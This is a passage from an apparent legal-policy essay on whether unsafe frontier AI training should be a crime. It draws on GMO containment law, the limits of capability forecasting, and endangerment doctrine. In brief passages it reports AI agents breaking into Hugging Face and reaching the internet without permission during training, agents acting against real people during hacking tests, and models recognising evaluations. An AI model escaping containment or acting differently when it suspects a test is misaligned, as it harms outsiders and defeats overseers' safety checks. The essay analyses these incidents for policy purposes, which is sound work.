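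A legislature could use the same two levels for AI, with unlicensed training as the basic offence and a longer sentence for unlicensed training with a hostile purpose. The basic sentence should be well below ten years, though, because the equipment in a uranium enrichment plant shows fairly clearly what the plant can produce, whereas a developer's chips do not clearly show what its model will be able to do.

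### Contained use of modified organisms

Biologists routinely make organisms whose properties they do not fully know, and European law regulates this work in two stages. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, and Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Britain wrote both sets of rules into its own law while it was an EU member and has largely kept them.

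*Contained use* means modifying, growing, storing or otherwise using the organisms under measures that limit their contact with people and the environment. It includes industrial production, such as growing modified bacteria in sealed tanks to make insulin. The technique used to modify an organism triggers the rules, even if the organism is harmless, much as a compute threshold covers harmless models.

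Before work starts, the person responsible must assess the risks to human health and the environment. They consider the original organism, the inserted genes and the likely properties of the result, then put the work in one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | Permission under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority before first using the site |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work as well |
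| 3 | Moderate | Wait for written consent |
| 4 | High | Wait for written consent |

Higher classes require stronger barriers, such as sealed rooms and filtered air. If a laboratory is unsure which class applies, it must use the stricter protection unless it has enough evidence to satisfy the authority that weaker protection is sufficient. The laboratory must also report accidents and review the assessment when new information casts doubt on it.

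Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply these duties. Breaching them is a crime under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, punishable by up to two years in prison. Directors are liable if they consented to the breach, connived in it *or were neglectful*, so a careless manager who would not be liable under section 72 can be guilty under this Act.

Prosecutors can bring safety charges without proving that anyone came to harm. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), legionella bacteria had grown in a museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to show only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The case concerned the 1974 Act's general duty to protect the public, which applies to every employer in Britain, including AI developers. But the duty covers only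 risks to health and safety, so a model that breaks into servers would usually fall outside it.

### Deliberate release

Under the EU's release directive, anyone who wants to run a field trial of a modified organism must submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain consent, even if they already have permission to keep the organism in a laboratory. Selling the organism requires a further consent, which initially lasts no more than ten years. The directive favours relaxing containment and increasing the scale of release step by step, and only if the results of one step show that the next is safe.

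In Britain, the Environmental Protection Act 1990 makes it a crime to release a modified organism without a required consent, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The defendant must have known, or had reason to believe, that the organism was genetically modified, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that it was dangerous. A defendant who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. Ministers can also issue a notice forbidding a release that they think would risk damaging the environment.

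The Act distinguishes a release from an escape. A person releases an organism by deliberately causing or permitting it to leave his or her control and enter the environment. If it gets out in any other way, it has escaped. The American release bills have no category for escapes, which would cover both the July 2026 incident and the theft of a model's weights.

EU countries set their own penalties. German law puts more weight on the danger the offender created than British law does, while British law treats unauthorised release as more serious than poor containment. In Germany, releasing a modified organism without permission and operating a genetic engineering facility without a required permit both carry up to three years in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender endangers someone's life, valuable property or important parts of the natural environment.

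### Whether a training run resembles contained use

A training run and a laboratory experiment raise the same basic legal problem, because the state wants precautions in place before anyone knows exactly what the work will produce. Under the contained-use rules, a laboratory commits a crime if it starts without a suitable assessment or the right barriers, but not merely because an organism turns out to be more dangerous than a competent assessment suggested. Under the same approach, a developer that honestly and carefully underestimated its model's hacking ability on day 0 would not commit a crime merely because it was wrong, but it would have to review the assessment on day 60.

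Contained use also continues for as long as the organism stays behind its barriers, so the rules do not depend on when an experiment ends. An AI law modelled on these rules would cover training, testing and internal use without defining when one stage becomes the next.

The comparison's most important limit is that biologists usually begin with a known organism and add known genes. AI developers can use the previous model as a guide, but on day 0 they have no comparable account of what the new training will add. If regulators always responded to doubt by requiring stricter protection, they might put every frontier run in the top class. This would be defensible for security, but expensive if each run also needed consent that took months to obtain.

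A containment rule for AI would have to cover both the model's weights and its actions. A modified virus has to leave the building to infect anyone outside, but a model can do damage through a network connection while its weights stay on the company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face. Internal use makes containment harder, because a model that works on real software needs access to real systems, whereas bacteria can make insulin inside a sealed tank.

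Laboratories can also follow detailed standards for airlocks, filters and sterilisation. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a sandbox was good enough, especially against a model that can find flaws its makers missed.

### Comparing the three approaches

The table shows how simple AI versions of these laws would apply to the example run, assuming that the company has a licence and a peaceful purpose but has not asked for consent to release the model.

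| Approach | Day 0: no proper security | Day 60: hacking result, run continues | Day 140: agents reach an outside server | Day 180: public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making for a criminal purpose | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Licensed production | Crime only if the licence requires the security | Same | Same | Depends on the licence |
| Containment and release | Crime | Crime if the company does not review its assessment or still lacks the security | Crime if containment was inadequate | Crime |

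Containment fits a frontier model best, because it allows useful work and applies different duties at different times. A purpose offence would be easier to prove against someone who wants to build a weapon, but it would never apply to the managers in the example run. A licence could include the same containment duties, so it would work better as a way to check compliance with them than as an alternative to containment.

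The British division of penalties also suits AI better than drug law's equal sentences for making and supplying, because it would still give a company that discovers a danger on day 60 a reason to hold the model back. Releasing open weights is especially similar to releasing an organism, because nobody can recall either. An online service is more like a field trial, because the company can stop it.

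Before copying the British prison terms, however, a legislature would need a regulator to write specific rules, such as who may copy the weights, which networks a test may access and which alarms must stop it. Telling developers to contain their models "adequately" would not be enough. With specific rules, an inspector could check on day 0 whether a developer was following them, and a manager could know before starting the run what would be a crime.

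## What can be known about a model's danger before it exists

Before a large training run, AI developers can accurately predict how well the finished model will predict text. They are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do, such as whether it could break into a hospital's network. Harm is even harder to predict, because it also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. California's drafters removed a requirement for this kind of forecast from SB 1047. A criminal court would face the same difficulty under a higher standard of proof.

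### Predicting loss

During the main run, a model learns by guessing the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it guesses. The model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as developers add compute or data. The figures in this example are invented.

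| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Improvement over the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.00 | – |
| 10^23 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 10^24 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| 10^26 (forecast) | 1.41 | 0.10 |

In the three small runs, each tenfold increase in compute brings 80% of the improvement that the previous one did, and an engineer can forecast the loss of a larger run by continuing the pattern. The loss is 1 + (C / 10^22)^−0.097, where C is the compute. It cannot fall below 1, however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 1.41 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 24%, up from 14% at a loss of 2.00. The three small runs needed for the forecast together use only about 1% of the compute of the largest run.

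The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run started.

However, a scaling law describes one way of training, and developers keep changing their methods. Some new methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times at 10^25. A company that tested such a method only in small experiments would underestimate how much it improves a large run.

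Outsiders usually cannot see those experiments, so they have to extend the trend from past models. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An outsider who extended the earlier line by nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the later line gives nearly 0.12.

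Estimates of the factor range from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that the break is a measurement error but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

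gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, people inside the company may have expected the break. A prosecutor would need their internal forecasts to find out, because outsiders' surprise proves little about what a developer knew.

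### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text involves hacking. An attack also takes many steps. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20, and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12% of attempts, at 95% in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. Steady improvement at the individual steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability.

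This makes early tests misleading. A tester who gave the 80% model 50 attempts would more likely than not see no successful attack. The same effect magnifies errors in a forecast. If a forecaster predicted 90% per step and the true figure was 95%, the forecast success rate would be 12% and the true rate 36%. In real attacks a model can often retry a failed step, so a forecaster would also have to estimate the effect of retries.

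OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, showed the same split. *Scaling hypothesis* points out that its loss followed the expected curve, but nobody had predicted that it would learn new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. The position is similar six years later. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics and that it expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The forecast is fairly precise about loss, but the abilities could be almost anything. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

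Loss also leaves out most of post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, even though its loss was clearly lower than o3's, according to a table in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). The table summarises *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, which accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

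In the example run, post-training starts on day 100. A perfect forecast of loss made on day 0 would therefore describe a model that the company later changes substantially.

Planned compute is an even weaker guide to a model's danger than loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the compute. Maldonado adds in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one without a large training run. A prosecutor could prove the size of a run on day 0, but a jury could not infer from size alone that the model would be dangerous.

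### How accurate ability forecasts have been

Forecasts of specific abilities are sometimes accurate. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues trained small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones, using about 1% of the larger models' compute. They first predicted each large model's loss on a test, then converted that loss into a score. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores for both models.

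Multiple-choice tests are an easy case, however, and the method sometimes fails even there. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Agents are harder to forecast because their results also depend on the software around the model and on how long it runs. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on data from 38 models. Their preferred method predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in a standard software-repair test by the start of 2026, when the best published scores were in fact about 81%. The forecast was fairly close, but it was for the best agent that anyone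 would build, and a criminal court would need to know what one company's next model would do.

Other forecasts of agents' abilities have been too low. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In early 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR's trend had it doubling every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four later models reached the predicted horizons one to three months early, and that the gap then widened. The trend implied a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

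Estimates of a model's capability also depend on how success is defined. The blog Entropic Thoughts discusses a METR study in which a stricter definition cut a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from 50 minutes to 8. Experts for the defence and the prosecution could therefore both use sound methods and still disagree by a factor of six.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a trend failing to predict a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known software flaws, into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone planning security around the trend would have faced Mythos Preview's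 abilities about seven months earlier than expected, a gap longer than the whole example run.

Mythos also shows that a mid-development result can mislead. An early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the April version was much stronger. Some of the tests used to compare the models were too easy to reveal the gap, because both scored near the maximum. A poor score on a hacking test at day 60 of the example run would therefore be weak evidence that the finished model would be safe.

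Even superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, have made the same kind of error by underestimating how fast AI would improve on standard tests.

These errors could give a manager a good defence to a charge of recklessness, because someone who relied on outside forecasts on day 0 could honestly have expected a much weaker model. But the forecasts would be no defence if the manager had told investors that the next model would be excellent at hacking.

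### What tests on a finished model leave open

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of relying on a forecast. Testing settles some questions about what the model can do, but far fewer about the harm it might cause.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not significant. The models had done well on written biology tests, so anyone judging by those scores alone would have expected more danger than the trial found.

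The trial did not prove that the models were harmless either. The researchers later estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that it made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested novices and models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist with a later model might do much better. The evidence is too weak for a jury to be sure that the models were dangerous or for a regulator to be sure that they were safe.

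The evidence on hacking is stronger, but it has similar gaps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a marked improvement in the model's ability to carry out simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn reported for the news site Digit, however, that the tests could not show whether the model could attack *well-defended* systems. Epoch AI also found it unclear how much the model had improved at discovering flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's partners had received up to $100 million of free use, so more searching might explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

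Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also reports early users saying that the results depended on skilled people to direct the model and check its work. An expert witness might therefore be certain that a model can exploit a given flaw but have little idea how many more successful attacks it would lead to.

Tests of how a model behaves are also weaker because a model that suspects a test may act differently. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of behaviour and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in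 a test of its behaviour in 96% of cases. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety, although suspicion does not show that the model changed its behaviour. The result is still useful evidence of what the managers believed, since they may have relied on it in good faith.

Testing can also be dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk tests for part of the summer and autumn after its agents acted against real people during hacking tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A law that requires developers to find out how dangerous a model is must allow for the time and security that testing requires.

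### What a prosecutor could prove on days 0, 60 and 100

In the example, the prosecutor could try to prove that the run *would produce a dangerous model*, that a manager *knew of a substantial chance* of this, or that the company *did not check*. The table shows which of these a jury could find beyond reasonable doubt from the evidence available on each day.

| Allegation | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 100 |
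|---|---|---|---|
| The run would produce a dangerous model | No, with a possible exception for successors to dangerous models | Current hacking ability, yes; future harm, usually not | Current abilities, yes; future harm, usually not |
| A manager knew of a substantial chance | Only if internal records show it | Yes, for managers who read and understood the result | Yes, with more evidence |
| The company did not check | Yes, if the law required a written assessment first | Only if the law required a test that the company skipped | Same as day 60 |

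**Producing a dangerous model.** On day 0, the prosecutor would need to forecast both the model's abilities and the harm it would cause, and the record of such forecasts leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt. The prosecution's case would be strongest for a successor to a model that was already dangerous. If a company trains a larger model with the same data and methods, an expert could say with some confidence that it will be at least as good at hacking as its predecessor. The defence could still point to planned changes, such as removing hacking material from the training data, and to safeguards the company would add before anyone used the model.

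By the time of a trial the model will often exist, and the prosecutor can test it. The tests would show how dangerous the model turned out to be, but not what anyone could have known when training began. If the authorities stop the training run on day 1, there will be no finished model to test, and the jury would have to convict on a forecast of the model's danger alone. An offence that depends on that danger would therefore be hardest to prove in the cases where the state acted early enough to prevent harm.

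On day 60 the checkpoint has a hacking ability that investigators can confirm from the saved copy. The finished model will probably keep this ability, although post-training could strengthen it or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. By day 100 the prosecutor has the model that the main run produced, but whether it would cause serious harm is still a matter of judgement.

**Knowing of a substantial chance.** The criminal standard of proof applies to what the manager believed, and a jury can be certain that the manager believed a danger was possible. Suppose the company's forecasters wrote before day 0 that there was a 20% chance of a model able to disable a hospital's network, and the manager replied to the message. The prosecutor could use that reply to prove that the manager knew of the chance. The jury would then have to decide whether a 20% chance was serious enough and whether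 the manager had a good reason to take it.

The example company has no such forecast, because the result on day 60 came as a surprise. General warnings, such as a chief executive saying in an interview that AI might cause a catastrophe, would not substitute for one, because they are about the technology as a whole rather than a particular training run.

The case is much stronger after day 60, because the prosecutor can show that a manager read the result, knew that the weights were poorly protected and let the run continue. The manager could reply that the test was unreliable or that a good score did not mean real attacks would succeed. That defence would be persuasive if the result was a small improvement on a multiple-choice test, but much weaker if the checkpoint had broken into a realistic copy of a company network. By day 100 the prosecutor may have forty more days of results, messages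 and ignored requests for better security.

A failure to check is the easiest of the three to prove, because the prosecutor needs no forecast and no evidence of what anyone privately believed. On day 0 there is no model to test, so the law could require only a written assessment of the planned run, and investigators could see whether the company had written one. From the first useful checkpoint onwards, the law could require tests at fixed points, and investigators could check the company's records to see whether it had run them.

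The example company ran a hacking test on day 60, so this charge would fail unless the law had also required other tests. Proving that a company tested badly would be much harder than proving that it did not test, because testers disagree about methods, and a test that was adequate in spring may be too easy by autumn. The legislature or a regulator would therefore have to specify the tests in advance.

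### The cost of waiting for better evidence

The evidence improves with every week of the run, but waiting for it is also risky. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the International AI Safety Report on this problem. The International AI Safety Report warns that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if abilities improve suddenly. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he also wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

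Later events have supported the passage. Fox observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the report discussed AI hacking largely in hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. Mythos Preview arrived soon afterwards, months ahead of the trend, so a government that had waited for proof would have had little time to prepare.

In the example run, waiting until day 100 would give the prosecutor better proof of what the model can do, but it would also leave the dangerous checkpoint poorly protected for forty days. A thief who copied it in that time would keep it whatever the later tests showed. A 20% chance of that outcome is a good reason to require better security on day 0, but it does not prove that the run would produce a dangerous model, and a court should not imprison anyone as though it did.

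## The argument for punishing unsafe training, premise by premise

A case for making unsafe training a crime has to explain why the state should act before a model is released, why anyone deserves punishment at that stage, and why a milder law would not be enough. The full argument has five premises.

1. A model can do grave harm before its developer releases it.
2. Nobody can undo some releases, thefts and escapes.
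3. Punishment that begins at release comes too late to change how developers build a model.
4. A developer who trains a model unsafely does an identifiable wrong at that time.
5. Civil penalties do not deter developers enough.

Therefore, a legislature should make some unsafe training a crime.

The argument also depends on the fourth premise. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth has good reason to regulate training but no reason to imprison anyone for it.

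### Harm before release

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The lasting damage was modest, but the incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) adds the risks of theft and internal use, and concludes that liability rules must cover more than commercial release, though the paper concerns civil claims for compensation.

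An opponent can accept all of this and still deny that training is the problem. A company could train a dangerous model on well-guarded computers with no outside connection, delete the weights, and hurt nobody. The harm comes from weak security, careless testing and risky internal use, which a legislature could punish directly.

In practice, however, developers can rarely separate training a model from storing and running it. The weights must be kept on a computer throughout training, so training a model also means storing it. Reinforcement learning also means running the model, because the model learns by acting, and OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission during a training run. With this answer the premise holds, but it supports only an offence of training a model *under unsafe conditions*, not one of training a model that turns out to be dangerous.

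### Harm that nobody can undo

Once strangers have copied a model's weights, no court can recover every copy. But a single leak may give a thief only a temporary advantage, because competitors catch up. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

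Attackers can still do a great deal of damage with a head start. If a thief had taken an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, attackers could have used it before Anthropic's partners had fixed the flaws in their software. Biological weapons are worse in this respect, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way developers fix software.

A harder objection to answer is that irreversible harm calls for prevention, and punishment is a poor way to prevent anything. An inspector who stops a badly secured training run protects the weights, but convicting the managers two years later is too late to do so. Supporters of a criminal offence must therefore show that the threat of punishment changes what developers do beforehand.

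### Whether liability at release comes too late

Taken literally, the third premise is false for most companies. A developer who knows that releasing a dangerous model will be a crime has a reason to build a safer one from the start, just as an architect designs a building to pass its final inspection.

Some civil proposals rely on this effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm their models caused, even if the developers had been careful. Catastrophic harm would include 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would owe nothing until such harm occurred, but the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, expects the bill to make them build safer models before release.

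But a release offence does not reach a company that never releases its model, or one that lets a thief copy a checkpoint. Even a company that plans to sell its model may find it hard to hold back the release. By day 180 it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and promised customers a launch date, so its managers will be tempted to believe reassuring test results. The premise should therefore be that liability at release can improve the product but does much less for security and containment in the months before release.

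### Why a careless developer attempts nothing

Criminal law already punishes some people who have harmed nobody, and attempts are the most familiar example. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal codes, had influenced new codes in 34 states by the time of that edition. Under section 5.01, a person who has not yet finished a crime is guilty of attempting it if they purposely take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly confirm the person's criminal purpose. Possessing materials can be enough if they are specially designed for the crime or if the person could have no lawful use for them in the circumstances. Someone who has finished acting is also guilty if they believe that the harmful result will follow.

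A careless developer does not fit either description. Suppose that on day 60 of the example run, the managers think there is a 20% chance that someone will steal the model and use it to shut down a hospital. They neither want this to happen nor believe that it will. If patients die, the managers may be guilty of causing death recklessly, but until then they have not attempted anything, because taking a risk, even a terrible one, is not the same as trying to cause the harm.

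The wording of the completed crime can change this outcome. For an attempt, the Code generally requires purpose for a person's conduct, and purpose or belief for its result. For the surrounding circumstances, it requires only the completed crime's fault element. Suppose the crime is *training a large model while reckless about whether the required security is in place*. Training is the conduct and the missing security is a circumstance. A manager who orders the run to start, aware that the security may be missing, could be guilty of an attempt even if an engineer refuses to start it. But if the crime is *producing a dangerous model*, the dangerous model is a result, so an attempt requires that the manager want such a model or believe that the run will produce one.

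The Code also gives a defence to someone who abandons an attempt, provided the change of heart is complete and voluntary. Stopping because an inspector is on the way does not count, and neither does postponing the crime until a better moment. A company that set out to build a model for designing pathogens and sincerely gave up the plan on day 60 could therefore escape conviction for the attempt. A careless developer who stopped on the same day would have no equivalent defence to a crime that was complete on day 0, unless the drafter wrote one into the statute.

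### Endangerment and catastrophe

Endangerment offences fit carelessness better because they require recklessness, not purpose. Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The drafters generalised it from narrower laws, such as those against reckless driving and reckless use of guns.

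State courts have applied offences of this type where nobody was hurt, but they usually require the danger to have been real and close. In *State v. Payne* (1999), the Tennessee Supreme Court asked whether other people had been in the "zone of danger" around a driver fleeing the police. In *State v. Fox* (1996), a Tennessee appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who fired a gun outside his apartment, because the prosecution had not shown that anyone was near enough to be in danger. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania court held that pointing an unloaded gun was not reckless endangerment, because frightening someone is not the same as endangering them.

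On day 0 of the example run, the weights are not yet dangerous, like an unloaded gun. On day 60 they are dangerous, but it is hard to say who is in the zone of danger, because a thief could use the model to attack a hospital anywhere.

Section 220.2, on catastrophes, is broader because it does not require the prosecutor to identify a particular person at risk. The section makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means. The list of means includes poison gas and radioactive material and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A prosecutor could argue that an AI model is such a means. The defence would reply that courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items, and that model weights have little in common with poison gas.

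Some states treat this crime more seriously than the Code does. In Pennsylvania, it is a third-degree felony, according to the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, with a maximum sentence of seven years. New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), which judges read to juries, states that the crime is complete "even if no such injury or damage occurs". The risk must be of serious injury to at least five people, or of damage to at least five homes or to a building that normally holds 25 people. An attack that could disable a hospital's ventilators would qualify, but the theft of data from Hugging Face would not.

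*Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005) shows how such a charge can apply to a business that carries on after a warning. A pier in Philadelphia had collapsed under a nightclub, killing three people. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge the men responsible with risking a catastrophe, because there was evidence that they had kept the pier open knowing it was failing. Although people died, the charge concerned the risk the men had taken before the collapse.

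The managers in the example run are in a similar position after day 60, except that more has to go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals the checkpoint, a 10% chance that the thief then attacks a hospital with it, and a 25% chance that such an attack seriously injures five people, for a combined risk of 0.5%. New Jersey's instructions require a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether 0.5% is substantial when the harm is so serious and the missing security would have been cheap. A more precise estimate might not settle the matter, since *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that probability alone cannot explain most offences modelled on section 211.2.

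The closest match to day 60 is the part of section 220.2 on *failing to prevent* a catastrophe. It applies to someone who knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable preventive measures, if they know they have a legal duty to take them or if they did or approved the act that threatens the catastrophe. New Jersey has a similar crime, according to New Jersey Courts. Managers who read the hacking result and leave the weights unprotected have failed to act in this way. However, the Code does not impose a general duty to rescue. For example, its drafters refused to require everyone who sees a dangerous fire to report or control it. An AI statute should therefore state the developer's duty explicitly.

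### Four objections from the theory of preventive offences

Legal philosophers have long worried about crimes that are complete before any harm occurs. One concern is that the harm may be *remote*, meaning it depends on what someone else later chooses to do. Simester and von Hirsch, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), argue that the state needs a fair basis for blaming one person for another's choice, and that merely foreseeing the choice is not enough. Baker makes a similar objection in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, using the example of a ban on begging. Some people defend such a ban on the theory that beggars make an area look unpoliced and so attract serious criminals, but the beggars have not helped those criminals do anything.

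This objection is strong against punishing a developer simply because a customer might misuse a model. It is weaker when someone's job is to guard against another person's crime. A company that stores explosives cannot excuse an unlocked door by saying the thief chose to steal, because the lock was there to stop thieves. The objection has no force when a model itself breaks into a computer, since no other person chose to do it.

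Another concern is that the defendant may still stop. Ashworth and Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), insist that the law should treat people as able to choose not to go through with a wrong. On day 0, the managers may intend to fix every safety problem before anyone uses the model, and convicting them of making a dangerous model would ignore this. But by day 60 the checkpoint is exposed, so the managers are already putting people at risk, even if they still intend to fix every problem before launch.

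The law must also give fair notice of what it forbids. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises American offences modelled on the Code because they do not define which risks are illegal. They only set out how a jury should decide whether someone deserves blame for ignoring a risk. Drivers can cope with this because everyone roughly knows what dangerous driving looks like, but AI developers disagree about which tests and safeguards are adequate. If a statute made it a crime to train with "unreasonable risk", managers might not learn what that meant until the verdict.

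Specific rules solve the problem of notice, but they also cover people who endanger nobody. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, gives the example of laws against underage possession of alcohol. Some teenagers are mature, and some who hold a drink never drink it, but they break the law anyway. If a training offence were equally broad, every frontier developer might commit it sooner or later, and prosecutors could choose which company to charge. A government could then spare its allies and prosecute a company that had criticised it. Such breadth is tolerable in minor offences because the penalties are low, but it would not be tolerable in an offence that carried a long prison sentence.

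Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008) argues that a crime of creating risk should require a substantial risk and some fault in relation to the harm the law is meant to prevent. A manager who misses a filing deadline would not meet this test, but one who knows that a dangerous checkpoint is unprotected and leaves it that way probably would.

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, take a different approach by separating two principles that theorists often confuse. The first is that the state may criminalise conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous. The second is that the state has reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, which does not by itself justify punishment. However, once the state has made a justified rule, breaking it can be wrong even if the same conduct was harmless before. For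 example, driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it becomes wrong in a country where everyone has agreed to drive on the right. The fourth premise can therefore be true on day 0, but only if a justified rule already exists and the developer culpably breaks it.

### Whether civil penalties deter enough

A large company can easily afford a penalty as small as SB 53's. The obvious remedy is a bigger fine, such as the EU's turnover-based fines. Criminal law is supposed to be a last resort, and no American legislature has yet tried a large civil penalty for unsafe training.

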